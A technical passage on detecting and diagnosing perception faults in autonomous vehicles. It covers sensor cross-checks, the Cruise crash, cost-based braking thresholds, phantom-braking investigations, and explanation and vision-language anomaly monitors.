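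Every 0.3 seconds, the monitor ran 18 tests on the lists of objects from the three sensors and the merged list. For each pair of lists, it checked whether they had the same number of objects and whether matching objects lay within 2.5 m of each other and had the same class. It compared two lists only where the sensors' fields of view overlapped and within 5 m of a drivable lane. The overlap requirement is a simple form of the assumption that both sensors should have seen the object. It accounts for where the sensors point, but not for whether the object has enough contrast to be detected.

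Comparing object counts is also crude. Suppose the lidar reported the tyre, but the camera missed it and reported a false object elsewhere. Both lists would contain one object, so the software would match the two and flag a wrong position instead of a missed object.

The table gives the percentage of failure modes that each method labelled correctly, and includes two simple rules for comparison. One attributes a failed test to every failure mode the test covers. The other attributes it to whichever source the designers considered less reliable. They ranked radar first, then the merged list, lidar and camera.

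| Method | Outputs | Modules | All | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 96.7 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 0.8 ms |
| Best graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 96.5 | 82.0 | 92.8 | 0.6 ms |
| Blame the less reliable source | 94.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 0.1 ms |
| Deterministic | 93.7 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 3.3 ms |
| Blame everything | 89.1 | 72.1 | 84.9 | 0.1 ms |

The probabilistic method was best overall, but the reliability ranking came within a percentage point of it and did better on modules. In the running example, the ranking would attribute every disagreement to the camera. That would be correct for a tyre but wrong for a ghost that both lidar and radar reported, so the ranking's score depends on how often the camera was at fault in these scenarios.

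Accuracy is a lenient measure because a method gets credit for every inactive failure mode it doesn't report. When the probabilistic method reported a failure, it was right 85.2% of the time, but it found only 67.1% of the failures that occurred. It also did worse at the easier task of detecting that something was wrong, succeeding in 76.7% of cases, compared with 89.1% for the deterministic method and both simple rules, because it sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm. A car could use a simple rule to detect that something is wrong and the probabilistic method to look for the cause.

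Combining two successive rounds of tests raised the best precision on outputs from about 90% to 97%. Antonante and colleagues also calculated a statistical bound on future errors, which was less than one expected mistake per round for most methods. The bound is probably too optimistic because it assumes independent samples, and rounds taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same drive are not independent.

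In an extra scenario absent from the training data, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision and correctly identified the camera as the faulty sensor. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Across ten runs in varied light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

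Much of that margin came from the low speed. At a constant 8.43 m/s, a car travels about 61 m in 7.19 seconds, which is almost the same as the distance to the cluster in the running example. At 20 m/s, the car would cover that distance in three seconds and need more than half of it to brake. With tests every 0.3 seconds, three rounds would fit in the one second available for diagnosis. The calculation takes less than a millisecond, so the tests could run more often if the sensors delivered data fast enough.

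The alarm also stopped for a few metres as the car approached. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but neither the lidar nor the camera detected it. Both lists showed an empty road, so no test failed. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the monitor could keep the deer in memory, since an object that leaves one sensor's view is unlikely to have vanished.

### The Cruise crash

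A driverless car made this kind of mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. At about 9:29 pm, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at 35 km/h and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

Cruise (2024) published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car still misjudged its situation several times within nine seconds.

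| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, at the last moment when braking could have avoided contact |
| −0.3 s | The robotaxi classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | It starts to brake and steer because it detects occupied space ahead |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h and records a side impact |
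| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again |
| 3.8 s | Its traction control reacts as her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation makes it begin to stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest |

The collision detection system noticed the impact but got its location wrong. To find the location, it looked up where the car had been tracking objects just before contact. The pedestrian was lying close to the front of the car, where the car's body blocked most of the lidars' view. The lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the system placed her at the side of the car.

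Because of that error, the car did not make the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The system rated a side collision as less severe and called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on to find a better one. The car dragged the pedestrian about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

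According to Exponent, better classification would not have changed this, because after a collision the software treated every object as a person unless it was a motor vehicle or another large object. The error was in the object's position. The car also had evidence against a side impact, since it had braked for something directly ahead a quarter of a second before contact. A check comparing the reason for braking with the supposed point of impact would have found the conflict and flagged the track as suspect. A side camera also showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but did not classify or track them.

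Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the car had been tracking a pedestrian, that another vehicle had hit her a short distance away, and that the car had then lost track of her. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from a remote operator. Exponent thinks that a human driver would probably also have hit her, but that an attentive one would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

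The car stopped only because of another wrong diagnosis. Its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others because it was spinning against the trapped pedestrian. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was* quotes the commissioned report's explanation that a diagnostic "indicated there was a failed wheel speed sensor", but the sensor was working. Without this error, the car could have continued for up to 30 m.

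Comparing one wheel with the other three is a reasonable way to find a broken sensor, but it assumes that all four wheels are rolling freely on the road. If that assumption could be wrong, a mismatch has at least two possible explanations, a bad sensor or something obstructing the wheel. The traction control event two seconds earlier suggested an obstruction, as did the collision almost four seconds before that.

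## Deciding how to act while the cause is uncertain

In the running example, several explanations for the cluster may still be plausible when the car reaches the point where it must brake. The car can't postpone the choice, because continuing at 20 m/s is also a choice, and after 1.33 s it can no longer stop in time. The best action depends on how likely it is that an object is there and how serious each mistake would be.

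### Costs and thresholds

Suppose the car can continue, ease off (slow down at about 2 m/s²) or brake hard. The penalties below are illustrative, and one unit is the nuisance of easing off unnecessarily.

| Action | Cost if the object is real | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ease off | 150 | 1 |
| Brake hard | 20 | 15 |

At a probability of 5%, one such cluster in 20 is real. Over 20 clusters, the total loss is 1,000 units for continuing, 150 + 19 = 169 for easing off, and 20 + 19 × 15 = 305 for braking hard. Easing off is therefore best, even though there is probably nothing there.

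A stronger response becomes better than a milder one when

p > A / (A + B)

where p is the probability that the object is real, A is the extra cost of the stronger response if there is no object, and B is the amount it saves if there is one. For easing off instead of continuing, A is 1 and B is 850, so the threshold is about 0.1%. For braking hard instead of easing off, A is 14 and B is 130, so the threshold is about 10%.

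The next table gives the average cost of each action at the probabilities found by comparing the sensors.

| Evidence | Chance that the object is real | Continue | Ease off | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 5% | 50 | **8** | 15 |
| Radar agrees | 61% | 610 | 92 | **18** |
| Camera detects nothing | 33% | 330 | 50 | **17** |

The car eases off the accelerator when only lidar detects an object and brakes hard once radar also detects it. It should keep braking even if the camera then detects nothing, although the object is now more likely to be absent than present.

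These costs suit an object that could be a person or a heavy piece of debris. If the object could only be a scrap of tyre, hitting it might cost 100 units at full speed and 15 after easing off. Braking hard would then never be the best choice, and easing off would be best if the probability that the object was real exceeded about 1%. The software therefore also needs a probability for each kind of object, but five lidar points at 60 m provide little basis for estimating these probabilities.

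Simulations support weighting misses heavily. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), misses were the most harmful kind of perception error. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 s on a highway, the automated car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared and began braking an average of 0.6 s late.

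### A vehicle close behind

Hard braking is more dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a vehicle follows 20 m behind the car at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react before braking equally hard. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops, the follower hits it after about three seconds while moving 9 m/s (32 km/h) faster. If the car eases off instead, the gap shrinks by only about 2 m before the driver reacts.

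Suppose this risk adds 60 units to the cost of braking hard, whether or not the object is real. The costs become 80 and 75, and the threshold for hard braking rises from 10% to 51%. The car should still brake hard at 61%, when radar agrees, but only ease off at 33%. The decision now also depends on how the software rates the camera. If it accounts for how easily the camera can miss dark rubber in daylight, the probability is 56% and braking hard is still better.

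### What false alarms have cost

Complaints about Tesla cars provide evidence on fairly mild false alarms. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into "phantom braking", in which cars using cruise control or Tesla's other driver-assistance systems slowed down for no apparent reason. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars and about 25,900 reports, after the agency removed duplicates. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 (NHTSA, 2026).

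At highway speed, a car typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) in one to three seconds. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and NHTSA identified no collisions. Many complaints described sunny roads with shadows on them. Some of Tesla's data was also consistent with a link to its switch to cameras alone in mid-2021.

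Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Publicity also affected how many people complained, so the decline is only a rough measure of the improvement. NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but added that it had not ruled out a safety defect. The result may not carry over to a driverless car, which has nobody to press the accelerator.

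The record for Honda's automatic emergency braking is worse. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about needless braking in the CR-V and Accord. Across all its sources, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents possibly related to the problem. In January 2025, NHTSA listed three crashes and eight injuries in a second investigation, which covered about 295,000 Insight and Passport cars. Many of these reports are drivers' allegations, and Honda said some customers might not have understood the system's limits. A jury later found for Honda in a class action over the braking, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*.

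Zoox's robotaxis provide clearer evidence of harm. NHTSA began investigating them in May 2024, after motorcyclists were injured running into the back of two that had braked unexpectedly. In a letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2024) noted that both vehicles had braked for a road user who was not ahead of them. People behind could not reasonably anticipate such braking. The agency asked how many times the software had braked harder than 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), well below the 6 m/s² in the running example.

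After analysing Zoox's hard-braking data, NHTSA (2025) concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles. According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), a vehicle might brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. Braking in the second case makes a rear-end collision more likely.

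The Tesla and Zoox figures support giving a false hard stop a much larger penalty than a brief, gentle slowdown, but they do not establish that the ratio should be 15 to 1. They also can't be used to compare crash rates, because NHTSA's summaries do not give the distance driven and the agency found the incidents in different ways.

Developers of an emergency brake can accept more misses to avoid unnecessary stops if the brake is a backup, because the main driving software should already have dealt with objects that stay visible for several scans. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a last-resort brake of this kind. In simulations with objects crossing the car's path, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%) and in 1.1% of the trials that needed no braking.

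Even a 1.1% rate of needless stops could be too high on the road, where collisions are much rarer than in the simulation. If one crossing in 10,000 led to an avoidable collision, the brake would make about 110 needless stops for each such collision. The real rate could be lower if ordinary crossings are easier to judge than the simulated ones.

### When more evidence is worth having

More evidence is useful only if it could change what the car does. When only the lidar has reported the cluster, easing off has an average loss of 8.45 units. If the car eases off while waiting for radar and brakes hard only when radar reports an object, the average loss falls by about 3.6 units to 4.8, provided the radar result arrives in time.

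Once radar has also detected the object, the camera result is worth nothing under the original losses, because the car should brake hard either way. The probability that the object is real would be 98% if the camera detected it and 33% if it did not. With a vehicle close behind, the camera result is worth about 15 units, because the car should ease off instead if the camera detects nothing.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a car that can query a large vision-language model in the cloud. Its system, SIGMA, creates several plausible versions of the scene that differ in what an uncertain object is and where it is. It plans a path for each version and estimates how much the path would improve if the true version were known. The car queries the model only if the expected improvement is large enough, and its own planner remains in control while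 it waits.

In a driving simulator, SIGMA made half as many unnecessary queries as a system that consulted the cloud at fixed intervals, and it completed over 6% more journeys successfully. But the estimate is limited by the list of possible scenes. If none of them contains an empty lane, the software can't calculate the benefit of discovering that the cluster is a ghost.

### Slowing down without giving up other options

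Easing off also gives the car more time. If gentle braking takes effect 0.3 s after the first sweep, the car doesn't have to brake at 6 m/s² until about 2 s after that sweep, instead of 1.33 s. Processing and brake delay take up another 0.3 s, which leaves about 1.7 s for diagnosis instead of 1 s. The extra time is enough for six or seven more lidar sweeps.

A simple system can have fixed levels of response. The emergency brake in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) chooses between no braking, light braking and maximum braking, based on the time to collision and an index of urgency. It does not brake for an object it has not detected, so it still depends on the detector to report faint objects.

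Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, plan a continuous response instead. Their planner computes a path that branches like a tree. For the first second the car follows a common trunk, because it does not yet know which explanation is true, and after that it has a separate branch for each one. The planner minimises

Σ_m p(m) C_m

where p(m) is the probability of explanation m and C_m is the cost of the path if m is true. Unlikely explanations therefore have little effect on comfort and speed. But the safety constraints apply to every explanation, however improbable, so the trunk must leave the car able to avoid the object.

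They tested the planner in 30 minutes of simulated driving with about 900 possible obstacles. When 90% of these were false, its average cost was 0.56, compared with 0.95 for a planner that treated every obstacle as real and 0.35 for one that knew the truth. When 75% were false, the costs were 1.21, 1.79 and 1.01 respectively. The car avoided all the real obstacles, and planning took less than 50 milliseconds on average.

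The safety constraints amount to giving a collision an infinite cost, whereas the cost table would let the car continue if the probability were below 0.1%. The car can't always meet these constraints. On the wet road in the earlier example, it could not stop within 60 m. If it can't steer around the object either, the planner needs another rule, such as minimizing the speed of impact.

A Zoox crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 shows the danger of relying on one prediction. Shepardson reported for Reuters that a car was approaching slowly from the side and the robotaxi, expecting it to keep moving, slowed and steered right. The other car stopped, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. A plan that also allowed for the car stopping might have avoided the crash.

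Moving can provide a better view as well as more time. At 40 m, about seven lidar beams in each row would hit the strip of tyre, compared with five at 60 m. If a lorry hides part of the lane, moving slightly to one side may reveal it. Phiquepal and Toussaint's driving planner cannot choose a movement to gain information, because it assumes the uncertainty will disappear after a fixed time. A sudden swerve is rarely a good way to get a better view, because many deaths involving road debris follow attempts to avoid an object.

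### Asking a person

Handing control to a human driver takes too long for the cluster, because the driver might need 2.5 s to look up and start braking, and the car would travel 50 m in that time. A handover is better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as dirt building up on a lens, or fog that the car can detect well ahead. The car should also slow down while it waits, unlike the Uber car in Tempe, which suppressed braking for a second.

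A remote operator needs time to receive the pictures, understand the scene and send an answer. *LAVQA* (2025) presents a system that lets a car send an operator questions, such as whether a gap is wide enough for a turn. It accounts for the delay by enlarging the area that each moving object might occupy before the answer arrives. For example, a cyclist moving at 5 m/s could travel 15 m during a three-second delay, so a gap that was safe when the car sent the question might have closed. In tests with a simulated delay, this reduced collisions by a factor of up to nine compared with a system that did not account for the delay.

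At 20 m/s, the example car would travel its full 60 m during a three-second delay. Once the car had stopped, an operator could still help by checking the pictures to confirm that the lane was clear.

### When stopping is dangerous

If an automated vehicle can't continue safely, it enters a minimal-risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual response as slowing down, pulling over, stopping and turning on the hazard lights. This works only if other traffic can cope with a stationary vehicle. A driver who comes round a bend at 20 m/s and takes 1.5 s to react needs 63 m to stop on a dry road.

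Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of stops that caused problems:

- In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and blocked traffic.
- In Austin in 2024, several automated vehicles pulled over in severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
- In Austin in 2026, a vehicle stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away.

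The reports do not show how often this happens, because Tandon and colleagues chose cases in which something had gone wrong. They show that the harm a stop can cause depends on where the vehicle stops and for how long. On a motorway, it may be safer to continue slowly to the hard shoulder if the remaining sensors can cover the route. On a railway crossing or in front of a fire station, the vehicle should normally leave the area before stopping.

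Moving to a better place can also be the wrong choice, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian trapped beneath it. After a possible collision, a vehicle should stay where it is until it has confirmed that no one is underneath, unless staying is more dangerous than moving.

### Aircraft and landers

An aeroplane needs airspeed to stay in the air, so it cannot pull over and stop as a car can. Its fallback is usually to keep flying steadily on the most reliable data, give the pilots more direct control and land when it can. A sudden manoeuvre in response to a false reading can do serious harm, as it did on Qantas flight 72. A drone that can hover has more time, until its battery runs low.

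A lunar lander has even less freedom to wait. Early in the descent it may be able to return to orbit, but near the surface it usually has to land. Hovering means cancelling the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², so each second uses fuel that could have changed the lander's speed by 1.62 m/s, and a reserve of 100 m/s would last about a minute.

Hakuto-R's slow descent was a sensible way to touch down, but it began about 5 km too high. The delay in touching down was evidence that the altitude estimate was wrong. At 0.5 m/s, an error of 20 m would have delayed the landing by only 40 s. As the delay grew beyond that, the rejected rangefinder reading became more credible and ignoring it became riskier. Software that kept checking whether the rangefinder or the altitude estimate was wrong could have started using the rangefinder again while the lander still had fuel.

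## Explaining the anomaly to people and to other software

When the car reacts to the cluster, its planning software, its driver and several other people may need an explanation. They need different details, and some need them much sooner than others.

| Recipient | Information needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Position, size and speed of the possible object, the uncertainty in each, and the probability that it is real | 0.1 s, or one lidar sweep |
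| Driver | What the car is doing and whether to take over | Under a second |
| Remote operator | The camera picture with the place marked, the time of the last detection, and who is in control | Several seconds |
| Engineer | Raw sensor data, scores, thresholds and software versions | Hours to days |
| Crash investigator | A time-stamped record of every detection, decision and alert, including any action the software suppressed | Weeks to months |

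The investigator's record must include what the software computed at each moment, because later data can hide an earlier mistake. In the Tempe crash, a list of the final classifications would not have shown that the software kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions.

### A full report on the cluster

Suppose the car meets the cluster in daylight on a straight, dry road, with no vehicle close behind. With the probabilities and costs from the earlier examples, a full report could contain these entries:

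| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Lidar | Five points in one row, 60 m ahead at 0.0 s. Detected again in four of the next five sweeps, approaching at 2 m per sweep and ending in a lower row |
| Radar | Stationary object 50 m ahead at 0.5 s |
| Camera | No object detected, but a working camera misses a strip of tyre 80% of the time at this distance |
| Sensor checks | All passed, including alignment |
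| Conclusion | 56% chance that the object is real, type unknown |
| Action | Eased off from 0.3 s, braked at 6 m/s² from 0.8 s, stopped at 4.0 s about 14 m before the object |
| What would change the conclusion | A camera detection would raise the probability to 94%. Steam in the picture and a manhole on the map would lower it to about 5%, and the car would only ease off |

The report also needs the rival causes, with the evidence for and against each.

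| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object, such as a strip of tyre | Steady approach in the lidar data, radar echo from the same place | The camera detected nothing, which is weak evidence |
| Rise in the road, misread as an obstacle | The points are close to the road surface | The road on either side is flat |
| Mirror ghost | A ghost could persist in the same way | No reflector between the car and the cluster |
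| Steam above a manhole | Could produce both the lidar and the radar echo | No manhole on the map, no second lidar echo |
| Worn lidar detector | The points began in a single row | The points moved to another row, and the radar agrees |
| Calibration fault | Could shift a roadside post into the lane | The alignment check passed |
| Deliberate deception | Timed laser pulses could imitate the cluster | The attacker would have to deceive the radar as well |

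Keeping the measurements separate from the conclusion lets an engineer correct the conclusion later. If fleet data showed that radar reports an object at 20% of false lidar clusters instead of 2%, the same measurements would give 11% instead of 56%. If someone later finds a piece of tyre on the road, the software should add the discovery as a new entry and leave the 56% unchanged, because an investigator has to judge the car by the evidence it had at the time.

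### One line for the driver

The driver's version could be "Braking: possible object ahead". It makes clear that the car is braking on purpose, so the driver is less likely to override it with the accelerator. "Tyre ahead" would claim too much, since five lidar points cannot identify a tyre and there is a 44% chance that nothing is there. The message leaves out the probability and the other possible causes because they would take too long to read.

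The car probably should not display an alert every time it eases off. With only a lidar report, 19 out of 20 such alerts would be false, and the driver might learn to ignore them.

A remote operator who joins after the car has stopped needs slightly more information, such as a picture with the possible object's location marked, next to the message "Stopped 14 m before possible object. Last detected 2 s ago. Car in control. Is the lane clear?"

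### Reasons that other software can check

Software can also use explanations to decide which sensor to trust. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) presents a method for this, called ADE. It treats the car as a group of subsystems that must justify their outputs to one another in a common language. The demonstration has three subsystems: vision, lidar and "tactics" (brakes, steering and power).

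The first step turns each subsystem's output into short symbolic statements that a program can compare with rules. The vision subsystem already produces words such as "vehicle". For lidar, the program finds an object's edges in the points and describes the object's size and movement. For tactics, it summarises the messages on the car's internal network. Each statement has three parts, as in (object 4, size, large) or (car, speed, fast).

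A reasonableness monitor then checks each description against common sense. For "a mailbox crosses the street", the monitor looks up "mailbox" in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and finds that it is an object. The monitor has a rule that objects cannot move by themselves, so it labels the description unreasonable and gives the reason. Adding "in a hurricane" reverses the verdict, because a storm can push a mailbox. The rules for driving actions come from the Massachusetts driver's handbook. A script extracted 221 candidate rules, and Gilpin kept 90. After an unreasonable verdict, the car should give the subsystem less weight but not ignore it.

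In the third step, a synthesizer compares the subsystems' reasons with a ranked list of priorities: passenger safety, the passenger's sense of safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only passenger safety. Under the rule for this priority, passengers are safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction and there is no threat, defined as a large, moving object near the car.

To test the rule, the synthesizer builds an argument tree by working backwards from "the passenger is safe" to the facts that would establish it. One branch requires steady motion and the other requires that no object is a threat. An object is harmless if it is stationary, far away or small. If the synthesizer finds none of these facts, it adds the object to the tree as a threat, along with the reasons. A person or another program can then query the tree, asking why the object is a threat or whether it would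 still be a threat if it were stationary.

The answer to the second question reveals a flaw in the rule. Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* defines a threat in a short program. Under that definition, a stationary object is never a threat, so the software would dismiss both the strip of tyre and a lorry parked across the lane. Replacing "moving" with "in the car's path" would correct the mistake for the lorry, but the tyre might still be too small to count. An engineer can at least find and fix such a flaw by reading the rule, which is much harder with a neural network.

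ADE identifies the report to distrust, not the broken component, so a mechanic would still need formal fault identification.

### How well Gilpin's method worked

Gilpin tested ADE on a simulation of the Tempe crash. The vision labels alternated among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, the lidar detected a large moving object, and the tactics subsystem reported that the car had been travelling fast and straight. The vision monitor found no common-sense reason for one object to have all three labels and recommended discounting the labels. The lidar object met all three conditions for a threat. In its final explanation, ADE recommended veering and slowing down because the car was going too fast to stop suddenly.

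That is a sensible answer, but Gilpin prepared the inputs with this crash in mind. The simulator could not show a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so Gilpin set the vision labels by hand and altered the lidar data to match a bicycle's length. ADE analysed the logs afterwards, so the test did not establish whether it would have been fast enough. In the real crash, the software first used the label "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, and full braking had to begin by 2.1 seconds before impact. A monitor that waited for all three labels would have had half a second to respond, while one that reacted to the first change of label, 5.2 seconds before impact, would have had about three seconds.

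A larger test used 18,538 labelled objects from the nuScenes driving data. Gilpin mislabelled or resized about half the objects in each frame and measured how often ADE's judgments were correct.

| Version of ADE | Correct | Correct objects flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

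All three columns are shares of the total, and about half the objects were correct, so the best version flagged nearly 10% of the correct ones. On the road, errors would be much rarer. If 10 labels in 1,000 were wrong, ADE would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 95 correct ones.

One of ADE's explanations shows that a system can correctly identify an error and still give bad advice. After Gilpin relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, ADE correctly flagged the object as too tall for a cone. It then recommended ignoring objects detected to the right, even though the pedestrian was there.

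The monitors also depend on their database, ConceptNet. In a test with 100 written descriptions, they misjudged 18, and Gilpin traced 14 of these errors to ConceptNet. It linked "hamburger" to "food" and "food" to "animal", so a monitor classified a hamburger crossing the street as reasonable. When 100 online participants rated how convincing 40 of the monitors' explanations were, the average was 3.94 out of 5. Such ratings are weak evidence of accuracy because an explanation can be clear and logical but start from a false fact, as in the hamburger case.

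### Asking a vision-language model

Hand-written rules cannot cover every strange scene. Some strange scenes contain only familiar objects, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights or a billboard showing a stop sign, and a self-driving car that recognises each object correctly can still react wrongly. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can often judge how the objects relate to one another.

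Such models are usually too slow to examine every frame, so developers pair them with a fast detector. The detector converts each camera image into an embedding and measures its distance from the embeddings of normal journeys. When the distance passes a threshold, the software sends the image to the slower model, which assesses the scene and may recommend an action. The strip of tyre is so small in the image that the distance might stay below the threshold. A disagreement between lidar and camera would be a better trigger for the cluster.

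Three studies of road vehicles measured the quality of the judgments. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called SAVANT on 1,020 real driving images, about half of them anomalous. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposed a monitor that checks the scene once or twice a second and can hand control to a fail-safe system. It tested the monitor on still images of damaged roads and practice clips for the British driving theory test. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) used 235 computer-generated clips to test a monitor that judges whether a car's action suits the scene.

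| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms on normal cases | Delay | Distance travelled at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVANT, five queries | 90% | 14% | 17.8 s | 356 m |
| SAVANT, retrained small model | 91% | 3% | 0.08 s | 1.6 m |
| Semantic observer, still images | 47% | 38% | 0.80 s | 16 m |
| Semantic observer, video | 77% | 47% | 0.49 s | 10 m |
| Action-conditioned monitor | 77% | 12% | 46.9 s | 938 m |

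The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but only the small SAVANT model and the semantic observer could answer within the one second the car has for diagnosis.

### Speed at the expense of explanation

SAVANT makes the model describe a scene in four layers before judging it: the street, the infrastructure (such as signs and signals), movable objects, and the environment (weather and light). Each description takes one query. In a fifth query, the model receives the image and all four descriptions and judges whether anything is out of place. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method caught 90% of anomalies (its recall), compared with 62% when the team simply asked whether the scene was anomalous. The labels may have favoured the method somewhat, because the same Gemini model drafted them before two people corrected them.

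The team then used SAVANT's output to retrain a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It answers in 0.08 s but produces only two tokens (fragments of text), so it can raise an alarm but not explain it. A retrained version that described the scene first took 13.9 s and was 84% accurate, compared with 94% for the faster version. Even the faster version, with a 3% false-alarm rate, would raise about 100 false alarms an hour at one image a second. Every version had the most trouble with environmental anomalies, such as unusual lighting and fog.

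The semantic observer is also limited to a one-word verdict. Runwal and colleagues set goals of at least 80% precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and 90% recall. On video, the observer reached 37.8% precision and 77.3% recall. On still images, its precision was 82.8%, which is above the goal but only 3.8 points better than random alarms would have scored, because 79% of those images showed damage. The team concluded that the observer must not be the only safety layer until its recall improves.

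They also found that one method of compressing the model cut its recall on video from 77.3% to 10.6%, while saving only 0.05 s. On still images, the compressed model had worked about as well as its alternative, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the failure.

The observer examines five frames spread over five seconds, and the example car travels 100 m in that time. At most two of those frames would show the strip of tyre before the car had to brake.

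### Judging what the vehicle did

A car can respond correctly to an unusual scene. For example, it should ignore a stop sign painted on a billboard, and stopping for one on a motorway is dangerous. Adejumo and colleagues therefore compare what the scene requires with what the car did.

In the first stage, the model receives up to 2.5 s of video, which ends 2.5 s before the end of the clip so that the outcome stays hidden. It outputs whether a safe driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. In the second stage, it compares that output with a description of the car's motion. In the billboard clip, the output was "continue", but the car stopped, so the monitor flagged an anomaly. An engineer gets an easily checked explanation that includes the expected action, the actual one and the reason for the expectation.

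The two-stage monitor was 83.0% accurate, compared with 74.5% when the same model judged the video in one step. It missed 25 anomalies instead of 51, so recall rose from 0.536 to 0.773. But it also raised 15 false alarms instead of nine, so specificity, the share of normal clips it correctly accepted, fell from 0.928 to 0.880.

A variant in which people had marked the best moment to end the first stage caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. The second stage was almost always right when the first produced a usable answer, so the main difficulty was recognising what the scene required.

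The comparison rule also treats continuing and slowing as compatible, so it would not flag a car that slowed for no reason, as in many of the phantom-braking complaints about Tesla. Accuracy may be lower on real roads, because all the footage was artificial and the team had chosen part of the prompt from more than 30 wordings by testing them on the same clips. With a median delay of 46.9 s, the method is better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to helping a moving car.

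### Acting before the model answers

A slow model is more useful on a vehicle that can wait for its answer. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) designed a system for autonomous boats with a human supervisor on shore. After an alert, a vision-language model receives the camera image with up to 15 numbered paths drawn on open water. It chooses a path or keeps the boat in place until the operator takes over with a joystick. At one knot, the speed they assumed after an alert, a boat moves 15 m in 30 s, while the example car would move 600 m in the same time.

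The models were tested on 40 harbour scenes with fires, diver flags, people in the water or warning signs. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, understanding its implications and proposing a suitable response. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 and took 5.7 s. GPT-5 at a high setting scored 0.87 and took 59 s. The difference in scores is within the margin of error, so the extra time brought little benefit.

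Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. In 68% of scenes, the best model chose a path that human raters considered acceptable, while always staying in place was acceptable in 45%. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the boat an average of 3.5 m farther from the fire after a minute.

The complete chain also worked in five runs on the water with a diver flag. But the team triggered the alerts by hand, so the runs did not test whether a fast detector would have noticed the flag. The model also took about 30 s to respond.

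Some answers gave sensible advice even though the model had not recognised the hazard. In the lowest-scoring quarter, the average score was 0.16 for recognising the hazard and 0.33 for the proposed action. "Slow down and keep clear" is reasonable advice near a diver flag, even from a model that has mistaken the flag for an ordinary buoy. An operator who read only the advice would not notice the mistake.

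### Whether an explanation reflects the real cause

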